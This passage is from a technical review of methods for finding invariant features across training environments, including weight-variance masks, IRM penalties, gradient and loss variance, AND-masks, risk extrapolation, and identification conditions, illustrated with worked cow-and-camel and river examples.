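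In another test, the four environments contained the same questions in different wordings. With 6,000 training examples, accuracy rose from 28.42% to 32.91%. With 188,000, it rose from 43.99% to 45.01%, and on the full data set the gain disappeared. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the full training set already covering nearly all the ways of asking a question.

Dividing by the size of the weights helped only moderately (47.60% against 46.17%), and evidence from a related method is weaker than it looks. In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) measure how much a trained model's sensitivity to each feature varies between environments, and divide the variance by the squared mean. On bicycle-rental data, an average of 75% of the seven features their method ranked as most causal were causal by the paper's own classification, compared with 61% without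 the division. But eight of the twelve features counted as causal, so seven picked at random would score 67% on average, which is better than the method did without the division and only slightly worse than it did with it.

### Why a variance penalty does not act like a mask

Teney and colleagues expect their penalty to remove unstable features from the network, because a feature that predicts differently in each environment would make the classifiers differ. The cow example shows that the objective alone doesn't guarantee this. The table gives the lowest value the objective can reach when the network supplies shape, background or both, with the log loss averaged over the two countries.

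| Features supplied | No penalty (λ = 0) | Very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| Background only | 0.413 | 0.423 |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0.562 |

For any λ in between, each value lies between its two columns, so shape alone is always the worst choice. This is because identical classifiers incur no penalty and give the same objective as pooled training, and letting them differ can only lower the minimum. Separate weights don't help shape, because its best weight is the same everywhere. So whenever the background gives a lower pooled loss than shape, it also gives a lower minimum of the penalized objective.

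The gain on VQA-CP was still real and depended on the choice of environments, so it probably comes from the course of training rather than the minimum that training approaches. Teney and colleagues stopped each run at its best accuracy on held-out questions, and they say the support for their method is only empirical. Averaging the classifiers may produce the gain by diluting spurious associations. If only one of fifteen classifiers is trained on the questions about sport, that classifier alone learns to answer "tennis", and averaging weakens this tendency until the penalty spreads it to the other fourteen.

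A mask avoids the problem because it doesn't trade variance off against loss. Each weight can follow the data, and the gate closes based on how far the weight moves, regardless of the loss. The random search on raw images has the same advantage in half of its rounds, when it accepts any change that lowers the variance. A search that minimized the sum of loss and penalty would reject such a change if the loss rose by more than the penalty fell.

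Masking also produces a list of dropped features that a person can inspect. The penalty makes each feature's weights nearly equal across environments, so after training their variance no longer shows which features were unstable. A mask, however, can only choose among the features it receives. If one activation responds to both body shape and green ground, the mask has to keep or drop the two together, while a method that trains the network at the same time could in principle separate them.

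### Later uses and criticism

Other researchers have discussed the variance mask more than they have tested it. In *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023) treat it as a form of feature selection and object that it works only for binary features, assumes the kind of spurious feature is known, and needs careful tuning. The first objection is correct for the published version, since u and v change only when a feature equals 1. The second is fair for the test with ready-made colour features, but less so for the search on raw images, where the network was given no definition of colour. The third fits poorly with the results, since the mask failed in four of 36 settings, although those settings all concern one small benchmark. The paper compares its own methods with several others, but not with the mask.

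The idea that spurious features don't last is safe only if good features are always observable, as Lesort (2022) points out in *Continual Feature Selection*. If good features also come and go, a feature that disappears may be either good or spurious. The mask is partly protected from this ambiguity because u and v pause while a feature is absent, so absence alone doesn't raise the variance. But the L1 penalty keeps shrinking the weight, which then has to grow again when the feature returns. That growth counts towards v and could close the gate on a good feature.

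The pause could cause the opposite problem in Lesort's experiments, where a small coloured square reveals the class of each image and the two colours change with each of ten successive tasks. If a colour appears in only one task, its weight may settle during that task and v then stops changing, so the mask would probably fail to suppress the colour. Lesort didn't test the mask but adapted several methods designed for multiple environments by giving them stored examples from past tasks. With a square on every image, their average accuracy stayed below 70%, compared with 96.73% for a model trained on images without squares.

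*Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Self-supervised Recommendation* (2022) also trains a feature mask with what it calls a variance loss, and tests the method with and without that loss on data from the delivery company Meituan. Without the loss, the mask still removed features but didn't improve recommendations under changed conditions. This agrees with the cow example, in which a penalty on open gates never selected shape alone. Neither this paper nor the work of Vlontzos and colleagues tests Javed and colleagues' running variance. In Vlontzos and colleagues' measure, the weight cancels out when the model is linear. *Continual Causality*, a retrospective on an event at the AAAI-23 conference, lists the mask among a few recent attempts to combine causal inference with continual learning, and says it is still unclear how to join the two fields.

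## What can be measured instead of the weights?

Measuring the variance of weights requires fitting a separate model in each environment, or waiting a long time for one weight to move. Most related methods instead keep a single predictor and compare the environments' losses at its current weights, or the gradients of those losses, which show how each loss would respond to a small change in the weights. Both take little compute, but neither measures the same thing as weight variance. The calculations below for the cow and river examples don't come from the papers, except where a source is named.

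### Gradients at shared weights

For a linear predictor with squared loss, the loss in environment e is the average of (y − w·x)² over that environment's data. Write Σ_e for the average of xxᵀ, the matrix of second moments of the features. The gradient is then

∇L_e(w) = 2(Σ_e w − E_e[xy]).

At the environment's own best weights, w_e, this gradient is zero, so E_e[xy] = Σ_e w_e. Substituting this gives

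∇L_e(w) = 2Σ_e(w − w_e).

The variance of the gradient between environments therefore depends on differences in both the best weights, w_e, and the inputs, Σ_e, whereas weight variance depends only on differences in w_e.

In the river example, rainfall is a cause of the river's level and sandbags are an effect. The best weight for rainfall is 1 in both environments, but rainfall's variance is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. If the shared weight is 0.9, the gradients are −2 and −4, so they differ even though the relationship between rainfall and the river's level is the same. The difference disappears only when the weight reaches 1.

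The opposite error is also possible, since the gradient variance can be zero when the best weights differ. With sandbags as the only input, the best weights are 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second, and the second moments of the input are 21 and 41. At a shared weight of 1, the gradient is 2 × 21 × 0.048 = 2 in the first environment and 2 × 41 × 0.024 = 2 in the second. The gradient variance is zero because the larger second moment in the second environment exactly offsets the smaller distance from its best weight.

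*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* combines gradient variance, in a form proposed by Masanori Koyama and Shoichiro Yamaguchi, with the clipped Gaussian gates described earlier. Its objective has three parts:

mean_e L_e(θ, μ) + α · Σ_j P(m_j > 0) + λ · Σ_k Var_e(∂L_e/∂θ_k).

Here θ denotes the predictor's parameters and μ the gate parameters. The first term is the average loss with the gates applied, the second penalizes the expected number of open gates, and the third sums the variance of each gradient entry across environments. For linear models, the method replaces the third term with ‖Var_e(∇L_e) ⊙ m‖², which multiplies each feature's gradient variance by its gate. Training can then reduce the penalty by closing the gates of features whose gradients vary across environments.

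This objective can select shape in the cow example, whereas the penalty on differences between classifiers could not. With log loss, the gradient for background alone is σ(w) − p, where σ is the sigmoid function and p is the share of photographs in which the background is right. Since p is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other, the gradient variance is 0.0025 at every weight. The gradient variance for shape alone is zero. If λ is above about 56, the objective is lower for the mask that keeps only shape than for the one that keeps only the background.

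In the river example, the same objective is lower for sandbags than for rainfall at every λ. With a weight of 1, both features have zero gradient variance, but the mean squared error is 1 for sandbags and 15 for rainfall. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* assumes that the link between unstable features and the target can change arbitrarily between environments. Here it changes only slightly, because the number of sandbags depends on the river level in the same way in both environments. If the noise in the sandbags doubled from one environment to the next, the gradients at a weight of 1 would be 2 and 4, and the penalty would no longer be zero.

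### The penalty of invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment, and checking this directly would mean fitting a classifier in each environment for every candidate representation. The practical version by Arjovsky and colleagues, known as IRMv1, multiplies the whole prediction φ(x) by a single number w, fixed at 1, and adds the penalty

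λ · Σ_e ( dL_e(w · φ)/dw at w = 1 )².

The number w is sometimes called a dummy classifier, as in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024). The penalty is zero when making all predictions slightly larger or smaller would not lower the loss in any environment.

The penalty squares each environment's gradient instead of taking the variance across environments, so equal nonzero gradients still add to it. For sandbags alone, the derivative is zero at a weight of 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second, so only a weight of 0 makes it zero in both. For rainfall, a weight of 1 makes it zero in both. In the cow example, shape alone has a lower total than background alone when λ exceeds about 19.5.

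However, one derivative per environment is a weak test for a predictor with several features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured-digits task to two cues, each +1 or −1. Digit shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every environment. Colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table gives the resulting predictors and their losses, measured as half the squared error. The two rows of weights follow from the outputs reported in the paper.

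| | Pooled training | Shape only | Practical IRM, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on shape | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Weight on colour | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Loss, colour right 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss, colour right 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss, colour right 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The practical method has zero penalty even though it relies on colour more than pooled training does and has twice the test loss of the invariant predictor. When shape and colour agree, it predicts ±0.956, which is too large in magnitude, since the best values are 0.946 and 0.929 in the two training environments. When they disagree, it predicts 0.294 in the direction of shape, which is too small, since the best values are 0.385 and 0.5. Scaling up all the predictions would increase the first error and reduce the second, and at w = 1 these effects cancel in both environments.

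Kamath and colleagues show that the method still produces the same predictor after adding any number of training environments, provided colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. The original definition, which allows any classifier on the representation, rules this predictor out.

The counterexample depends on the percentages chosen. In the cow example, where shape is right 75% of the time and colour is right 80% and 90% of the time, the practical penalty does select shape alone. The counterexample also assumes exact knowledge of each environment and a perfect search. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with the counterexample's percentages, the practical method did about as well as pooled training, not worse. On the original percentages it did clearly better. But even on those percentages, choosing the run with the lowest training objective gave a higher test loss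 than always predicting 0.

Sampling error is another problem for a very strong penalty. To imitate estimates from finite data, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rate of shape from 25% in each of three environments to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and made similar changes to colour. No useful predictor then satisfied all three conditions exactly, and the method learned to predict 0 for every input. In practice λ has to be finite, and there is no principled way to choose it without data from the test environment.

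### A budget of open gates

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, add a mask to this kind of training. They minimize the losses plus an invariance penalty, subject to a limit K on the number of open gates:

minimize Σ_e L_e + λ · J, with m ∈ {0, 1}^d and Σ_j m_j ≤ K.

J can be the practical IRM penalty or the variance of the losses. During training, the procedure samples the gates with the Gumbel-Softmax method, and after each step it adjusts their probabilities to keep the expected number of open gates within the budget.

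In the two-cue counterexample, K = 1 would exclude the predictor that combines shape and colour. Shape alone has a loss of 0.18 and colour alone about 0.35, so the mask would keep shape. But this works because shape is the stronger cue and K matches the number of invariant features, which is unknown in most real problems.

Zhou and colleagues studied a different problem, overfitting. A linear model with more features than training examples can usually fit every example exactly. Every loss and gradient is then zero, so the invariance penalty is also zero, even if the model relies entirely on spurious features and noise. No choice of environments prevents this. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, likewise prove that invariant risk minimization turns into pooled training when the model overfits. Zhou and colleagues found that, on coloured digits, the practical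 method's test accuracy fell as the hidden layer grew beyond 160 units, while its training accuracy kept rising.

A budget limits this overfitting by leaving too few gates for all the spurious and random features. Zhou and colleagues say it has to apply throughout training, because a network pruned afterwards may already have lost the invariant features. They report accuracy gains of up to 29 points over earlier methods, though gains that large are not typical.

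In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, Du and Banerjee say that the proof of how many examples the method needs confuses sample averages with population averages. Their corrected analysis uses a related penalty, and the number of examples it requires grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, but polynomially with the number of invariant ones. They also point out that the deep-network version prunes connections inside the network and leaves the last layer dense, so it doesn't select features the way an input mask does. They make the last layer sparse instead, which also lets them use pretrained networks.

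### Masks on updates

Some methods called masks don't multiply the inputs at all. The AND-mask by Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, acts on the gradient during training. For each parameter, it counts how many environments have a positive gradient and how many a negative one. If too few agree, the parameter stays where it is for that step. With d environments and a threshold τ between 0 and 1, the mask for parameter j is

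1 if |Σ_e sign(∂L_e/∂θ_j)| ≥ τd, and 0 otherwise.

Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate the idea with two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with red arrows showing the solutions and the other with handwritten notes. A learner could memorize what the arrows and notes mean, or learn chess. Only the rules of chess help with both books, so only they should produce gradients that agree across the two.

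The AND-mask works less well on a spurious feature that helps everywhere but by different amounts. In the cow example, if a predictor uses only the background and its weight starts at 0, the gradients from both countries increase the weight until it reaches 1.39, the best value in the first country. Beyond that point the gradients have opposite signs, so the updates stop. The weight is lower than the pooled value of 1.73, but the predictor still classifies everything on grass as a cow. A variance-guided mask could close the background's gate instead.

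Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *SAND-mask*, describe further difficulties. If the signs from n environments are random, they all agree with probability 2/2ⁿ, so with many environments a parameter may hardly ever move. The method depends on momentum, which keeps a parameter moving on the strength of earlier gradients. It is also sensitive to noise, because a tiny gradient with the wrong sign counts as much as a large one. The SAND-mask replaces the yes-or-no decision with

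m = max( 0, tanh( (|mean_e sign(∂L_e/∂θ_j)| − τ) / s² ) ),

where s² is the variance of the gradients divided by the square of their mean. Updates shrink when the gradients differ in size as well as when they differ in sign. With τ = 0.9, the background weight in the cow example receives almost its full update at 0 but only 26% of it at 1.2. This slows the approach to 1.39 without lowering the weight again.

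The AND-mask and SAND-mask have had mixed results. Shahtalebi and colleagues tested them on DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image data sets in which the test environment is absent from training. When they chose settings using only the training environments, average accuracy was 66.6% for pooled training, 65.5% for the AND-mask and 64.6% for the SAND-mask. Choosing settings on the test environment raised the SAND-mask's accuracy on coloured digits to 62.3%, compared with 58.6% for the AND-mask and 67.7% for invariant risk minimization. On a synthetic task with 16 environments, the AND-mask clearly outperformed the alternatives, scoring 88.0% compared with 45.8% for pooled training and 49.2% for the SAND-mask.

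Neither mask is used after training, so the finished predictor receives every input and keeps any weight it has learned on a spurious feature. Shahtalebi and colleagues also note that neither mask is part of the objective, so training has no signal to stop once the environments agree, and the remaining loss keeps moving the parameters towards a worse solution.

### Comparing losses

Losses are simpler to compare than gradients, since each environment has just one. In 2021, David Krueger and colleagues proposed risk extrapolation, whose common form minimizes

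mean_e L_e + λ · Var_e(L_e).

In the cow example, shape alone has a log loss of 0.562 in both countries, so the variance of its loss is zero. The background, with its pooled weight of 1.73, has losses of 0.509 and 0.336. Shape alone has the lower total when λ is above about 45.

*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to score masks. For a given mask, the method trains a small predictor on the masked inputs in each environment, freezes it, and calculates the mean and variance of its losses on held-out data. The gradient of this score shows how to change the mask.

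Fitting a separate predictor in each environment changes what the variance measures. Suppose the background matched the animal in 90% of photographs in one country and only 10% in another. Each country's predictor would learn the rule that holds there, and both would have a log loss of 0.325, so the variance would be zero even though the relationship had reversed. A single shared predictor, or a comparison of the two weights, would reveal the reversal.

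The strength of the penalty, λ, also matters. Malarkkan and colleagues set λ to 0.1 by default and tried values up to 0.5. In the original cow example with separate predictors, the background would have a lower total than shape for any λ below about 19.5. A λ of 0.1 would therefore be far too weak here, though it may be strong enough for their data, because the scale of the loss differs between problems.

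To avoid getting stuck in a poor solution, the method guides its search with a diffusion model as well as the gradient of the score. It first builds a pool of 500 plausible masks using standard selection methods and a test for invariance across environments. The diffusion model learns what these masks have in common by training to reconstruct them from noisy versions. The method then updates each of ten random masks in 100 noisy steps, with this combined guidance. It finally selects the k features that appear most often in the top k of the ten results.

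Malarkkan and colleagues tested the method on six classification and six regression data sets, all tabular, by fitting a simple linear model to the selected features. The method had the best average result on all twelve. On German credit data, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and misses, was 0.725, compared with 0.712 for invariant causal prediction and 0.695 for random-forest importance. On a data set of physical activities, the scores were 0.984, 0.835 and 0.825, in the same order. On Boston house prices, the mean squared errors were 15.06, 16.16 and 17.23.

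These results provide little support for loss variance itself. When Malarkkan and colleagues optimized the same score directly, without the diffusion model and the sampling, the selected features did worse than random-forest importance on all twelve data sets. They also tested removing the diffusion model, the sampling and the invariance test individually, but not the variance term, so the gain may come from the pool of masks and the averaging over ten runs.

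Two of the paper's tables also disagree, giving the same method F1 scores of 0.725 and 0.762 on credit-card data. According to the text, the method varied least between environments on one regression data set, but its standard deviation there was 2.08, against 2.06 for invariant causal prediction. Most importantly, the environments were designed to have different input distributions but the same prediction task, which doesn't necessarily make any feature spurious. The earlier comparison of the recommender-system mask with and without its variance loss is a more direct test of a variance term.

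### When one environment is harder

An invariant predictor doesn't have to be equally accurate in every environment. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a regression in which the noise varies between environments, as it does in the river example. Using only rainfall, with a weight of 1, gives a mean squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, so the loss variance is 25. Using only sandbags, with a weight of 1, gives an error of 1 in both. No other linear combination of the two features has equal losses, so a strong enough penalty selects sandbags, which are an effect, over rainfall, which is the cause.

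Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, study a related case in which the relationship is the same everywhere but difficult inputs are more common in some environments. Suppose predictions from body shape are wrong for 10% of sharp photographs and 40% of blurred ones in both countries. If 80% of photographs are sharp in the first country and 20% in the second, the overall error rates are 16% and 34%. Loss variance then penalizes shape only because the second country has more blurred photographs.

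Their remedy weights each example's loss by how common its invariant features are in the other environment.

| | Sharp photographs | Blurred photographs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.016 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.064 | 0.080 |
| Country 2 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.016 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.064 | 0.080 |

The weighted losses are equal, so the penalty on their squared difference is zero. Wong and colleagues prove that this kind of weighting makes a linear regression ignore the spurious features, provided the environments outnumber those features and differ enough.

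Wong and colleagues tested the weighted penalty on a version of the coloured digits in which some digits have more label errors than others and the mix of digits differs between environments. Ordinary loss variance penalised a shape-based predictor more than a colour-based one (0.0011 against 0.0004), while the weighted penalty was zero for shape and 0.0008 for colour. Changing the mix of digits lowered the accuracy of networks trained with loss variance from 67.4% to 58.2%, but that of networks trained with the weighted penalty only from 75.1% to 74.7%. They chose the settings for all methods using data from the test environment, which is rarely available in practice.

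The remedy is also circular, because the weights depend on how common the invariant features are, and the method is meant to find those features. Wong and colleagues alternate between estimating the frequencies and training the predictor, but don't prove that this converges. The benefit was small on five data sets of real images, where the weighted method averaged 62.5%, compared with 62.0% for pooled training and 61.0% for ordinary loss variance.

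Weighting doesn't help if one environment is noisier for the same inputs. If the second country's labels were less reliable, so that its error rates were 20% for sharp photographs and 50% for blurred ones, the weighted losses would be 0.080 and 0.112. Likewise, even after weighting, the rainfall predictor's loss would be twice as high in the second river environment as in the first, because the second has twice the noise at every level of rainfall.

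Differences in loss between environments can still help in choosing between features. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features that are each invariant but can't be combined into an invariant predictor. Using the first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while using the second gives 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in every training environment, minimizing the training loss selects the second feature, which is worse wherever θ is positive. A penalty on loss variance would favour the first.

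The table compares the signals. Its last column shows which of two river predictors, rainfall or sandbags, has a value of zero when each has a weight of 1. For weight variance, the column refers to the best weight for that feature alone.

| Signal | What it measures | When it is zero | Zero in the river example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight variance | Differences between the environments' best weights | All environments have the same best weights | Rainfall |
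| Gradient variance | Differences in how the losses respond to a change in the shared weights | The gradients are equal, even if they aren't zero | Both |
| Practical IRM penalty | How strongly each loss responds to rescaling all predictions | No environment gains from a small rescaling | Rainfall |
| Loss variance | Differences in average loss | All environments have the same average loss | Sandbags |
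| Weighted loss difference | Differences in loss after matching the mix of invariant inputs | The matched losses are equal | Sandbags |

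## When does a steady weight show an invariant relationship?

In the river example, the weight on rainfall is 1 in both environments, and rainfall causes the river's level. The example's equations make the steady weight fall on a cause, but in other data a feature can have a steady weight without being a cause, or the reverse. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, worked out when comparing environments can identify the lasting relationship for linear predictors. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, extended the results to neural networks. The worked numbers below don't come from the papers unless a source is named.

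### The linear model and the identification condition

Both papers assume that some set of features, S*, has the same relationship to the target in every environment. In the linear version,

Y = β* · X_S* + ε, with E[ε | X_S*] = 0.

Here X_S* contains the features in S*, β* contains their weights, and ε is noise that averages zero whatever values those features take. The weights β* are the same in every environment, but the distribution of the features, the spread of the noise and the noise's relationship to the other features can change. In the river example, S* contains only rainfall, β* is 1, and ε is the part of the river's level that rainfall doesn't explain.

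Sandbags are outside S* but correlated with ε, because people respond to the whole level of the river, including the part that rainfall doesn't explain. A regression that includes sandbags uses them to predict the noise. This lowers the error but moves the weights away from β*. According to Fan and colleagues, the best weights in environment e are

β* + Σ_e⁻¹ E_e[xε],

where Σ_e is again the matrix of second moments. For rainfall and sandbags, the second term is (−0.909, 0.909) in the first environment and (−0.952, 0.952) in the second. Adding it to (1, 0) gives the joint weights found earlier, such as 0.091 for rainfall in the first environment.

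The *identification condition* says that any set of features containing a spurious feature correlated with the noise must have best weights that differ between some two environments. If β^(e,S) denotes the best weights in environment e when the predictor can use only the features in S, then for each such S there must be environments e and e′ with

β^(e,S) ≠ β^(e′,S).

In the river example, two sets contain sandbags. The weight on sandbags alone and the joint weights all differ between the environments, so the condition holds. With thirty features, one of them spurious, the condition covers more than 500 million sets.

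"Correlated with the noise" means correlated on average over environments. If a feature rises with the noise in one environment and falls equally as the noise rises in another, the two biases cancel in pooled training, so the feature does not count as correlated under the condition.

Fan and colleagues call the condition nearly minimal. If it fails for jointly Gaussian data, some set with a spurious feature predicts the same average target everywhere, just as S* does. A method that compares only these averages then can't tell which set is the right one. If the condition holds, the weights β* are the unique minimum of

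pooled squared error + γ · Σ_j Σ_e ( E_e[(Y − β·x) x_j] )²,

provided γ is large enough. The first sum includes only features with nonzero weights, so each feature in effect has a gate of 0 or 1. The penalty is zero when the remaining errors are uncorrelated with every open feature in every environment.

The condition requires at least one weight in the set to change, but this need not be the spurious feature's weight. Which weight changes depends on the other features in the fit. A mask that calculates one variance per feature therefore needs more than this condition to work reliably.

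### When the target's own mechanism changes

The model allows interventions on the features but not on the equation that produces the target. Suppose engineers dredge the river before the second environment, so that each unit of rain raises the level by 0.6 instead of 1. The variances of rainfall and of the noise stay at 10 in both environments. The weight on rainfall alone falls from 1 to 0.6, while the weight on sandbags alone falls only from 0.952 to 0.932. A mask that compares how much each weight varies across environments would close the gate on rainfall before the one on sandbags.

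Rainfall's weight has high variance because its relationship to the level really did change. It is a mistake to treat sandbags as more trustworthy, since their learned weight could still change completely if the council started delivering them.

Both papers require only the average relationship to stay the same, so the noise can vary more in some environments than in others. Peters and colleagues' linear model, as Fan and colleagues describe it, requires the noise to have the same distribution in every environment. In the original river example, rainfall meets the first requirement but not the second, because the noise variance doubles from 10 to 20.

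### When a spurious link stands still

If a spurious link is constant throughout training, its weight doesn't show that it is spurious. This happened when Javed and colleagues fixed the link between colour and label at 85%. More data from the same environments doesn't help. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) warn in their survey, *Causal Machine Learning*, that causal assumptions are often impossible to test with the data at hand. The assumption that a link is invariant is one of these, because the training data can't show whether a link that has been constant so far will change later.

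But not every spurious feature needs its own intervention. Gu and colleagues consider environments that differ through interventions on the features, with no hidden causes. To exclude all effects of the target, it is enough to intervene on the direct effects that are not caused by other direct effects. The remaining effects change as a result.

For example, suppose the river's level Y has a variance of 1. Sandbags equal sY plus noise, and lorries equal the level plus the sandbags plus noise. Each noise term has a variance of 1. If s changes from 1 to 2, the weight on sandbags when they are the only input used to predict Y falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The weight on lorries when they are the only input falls from 0.333 to 0.273, although the equation for lorries hasn't changed.

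In theory, any change in the link between environments is enough, but in practice the penalty strength γ and the amount of data needed depend on how much the link changes relative to its strength. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with the cows and camels. If the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs in one environment and 60% in the other, a moderate γ should work. The same is true for 51% and 53%, because the link is weak. With 90% and 89%, the link is strong but hardly changes, so the method needs a much larger γ and more data.

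### When movements cancel out

An intervention can change a spurious feature's link to the target and still leave its weight the same. In an example by Fan and colleagues, X₁ has a variance of 0.5, and Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance 0.5, so Y has a variance of 1. The effect X₂ equals sY plus noise of variance 1. The best weight on X₂ alone is

s / (s² + 1),

which is 0.4 for both s = 1/2 and s = 2. In their 2025 paper, Gu and colleagues use exactly these two values as an example in which the identification condition fails.

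| | First environment, s = 1/2 | Second environment, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on X₂ alone | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean squared error with X₁ alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error with X₂ alone | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Joint weights on X₁ and X₂ | 0.89 and 0.22 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

The cause and the effect have equally steady single-feature weights and the same average error, 0.5, so neither measure distinguishes them. The error for X₂ differs between environments, so loss variance would favour the cause here, although it favoured the effect in the original river example.

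Exact cancellation requires the two values of s to multiply to 1. Gu and colleagues point out that this has probability zero if the values are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. This result is less reassuring with limited data, because near-cancellation is more common. If s rises from 0.8 to 1.2, the link becomes 50% stronger, but the weight rises only from 0.488 to 0.492.

Weights also don't reflect a shift in a feature's average. Suppose the river's level has a variance of 20 in both environments, and in the second the council delivers 1,000 extra sandbags to every street. If the regression has an intercept, the weight on sandbags is 0.952 in both environments and only the intercept changes. A predictor that keeps the first environment's intercept would overestimate the level in the second by 952. Gu and colleagues' nonlinear version of the condition compares entire predictions,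 so it would detect this change, but a mask based on weight variance wouldn't.

### Hidden common causes

Suppose a reservoir upstream releases an amount of water X, and snowmelt H, which nobody records, increases both the release and the river's level:

X = H + U

Y = X + H + noise

U stands for everything else that affects the release. One extra unit of released water always raises the river by 1. But the release also carries information about snowmelt, so with Var(H) = 1 and U independent of H, the regression weight on X is

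1 + 1 / (1 + Var(U)).

The weight is 1.5 when Var(U) = 1 and 1.2 when Var(U) = 4. It therefore varies even though the feature is a real cause with a constant effect, and a mask might drop the feature.

Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, and a third environment has Var(U) = 9. Predicting from the release with its pooled weight from the first two environments, 1.29, gives a mean squared error of 2.2, compared with 14 for dropping the release and always predicting the average. The weight is unstable, but the release remains very useful across the range in which it varies. Weight variance alone doesn't distinguish this case from a link that could reverse.

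Fan and colleagues exclude hidden common causes from their causal interpretation, because correcting for them would require further assumptions. Gu and colleagues allow one hidden cause of the target, provided it doesn't influence the target's other direct causes. Their method can then keep the hidden variable's observed causes as substitutes for it. For example, if the station recorded air temperature, temperature could partly substitute for snowmelt. But the reservoir example doesn't meet their condition, because snowmelt also influences the release.

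### Curved relationships

A linear weight summarizes a curve by its average slope, which depends on where the data lie. Braking distance, for example, grows roughly with the square of speed. Suppose Y = X² exactly, where X is normally distributed with mean μ and variance 1. The best linear weight on X is then 2μ, which is 6 for town traffic with a mean of 3 and 10 for faster roads with a mean of 5. Because this variance is large, a mask might drop X, the only cause, even though the relationship is the same in both environments and has no noise. If the predictor receives X² as a feature, the weight on X² is 1 in both environments.

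The weight can also stay the same when the relationship changes. If Y = X + aX² plus noise and X is normal with a mean of 0, the linear weight on X is 1 for every a. An environment with a = 0 and one with a = 1 therefore have the same weight, although the relationship is a straight line in the first and a parabola in the second.

To detect such changes, Fan and colleagues suggest also testing whether the remaining errors correlate with functions of each feature, such as its square. For jointly Gaussian data this adds nothing, because a linear fit already captures the whole average relationship. Gu and colleagues use neural networks for both the predictor and the test, so they don't have to specify the form of the curve in advance.

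### How many environments are enough?

One environment is not enough if the only assumption is the linear model above. Fan and colleagues prove that for any weights that use features outside S*, there is a distribution consistent with the model under which those weights are the best. Two environments can be enough to choose among any number of given features if the identification condition holds. For a set of ten features to pass, all ten weights have to agree between the two environments, which is unlikely to happen by chance if the set includes a spurious feature.

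The practical penalty of invariant risk minimization lacks this advantage because it checks only a single number per environment. Gu and colleagues compare this to checking whether two lists have the same sum instead of the same entries.

They also tested their own method with two environments on photographs of water birds and land birds. In the first environment, 95% of water birds appeared on water and 90% of land birds on land. In the second, the figures were 75% and 70%. The features were 500 activations of a network already trained on other images, and the method used Gumbel gates to learn which of them to use. In the test photographs, only 2% of the birds of each kind had their usual background. The method performed about as well as a linear classifier trained on photographs in which the background carried no information. Invariant risk minimization did worse than a lasso fitted to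 the second environment alone.

The search remains hard even with enough data. In the 2025 paper, Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any useful invariant set exists is NP-hard, even with two environments, a linear model and exact knowledge of the relevant averages. The result also covers problems that satisfy the identification condition. No known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Comparing the weights of two regressions takes very little time, so if they are right, a mask based only on this comparison must give wrong answers in some cases, even with unlimited data.

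Learning the features at the same time makes the problem harder in another way, because a network can combine unstable features into a steady one. Suppose the network in the cow example can measure green ground and fences. For cows, the green measurement averages 2 in the first country and 1 in the second, and the fence measurement averages 1 and then 2. For camels, these averages are negated. All measurements have independent noise with a variance of 1. The best classifier gives green a weight of 4 in the first country and 2 in the second, and fences a weight of 2 and then 4, so a mask could detect that both are unstable.

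But if the network adds the two measurements into one feature, that feature averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, and its best weight is 3 in each. It classifies 98% of photographs correctly, compared with 84% for a shape measurement that averages 1 and −1 with the same noise as each background measurement. So the new feature has a steady weight and is more accurate than shape, even though it consists entirely of background. A third country where both background measurements average 1 for cows would reveal the problem, because the feature's weight there would be 2. No other linear combination of the two measurements would have the same weight in all three countries either.

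In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove the general result for this kind of model. If there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, and the environments' average spurious features are linearly independent, a learned linear representation can rely on spurious features and still have the same best classifier in every environment, with lower training error than the best invariant predictor. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, every useful solution ignores the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. The coloured digits have only one spurious dimension, ink colour, so by this count their two training environments are enough. The backgrounds of real photographs probably have far more spurious dimensions.

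Gu and colleagues similarly state that learning a linear representation requires at least as many environments as the representation has dimensions, even when the number of dimensions is known in advance. They conjecture that no finite number of environments is enough for very flexible nonlinear representations.

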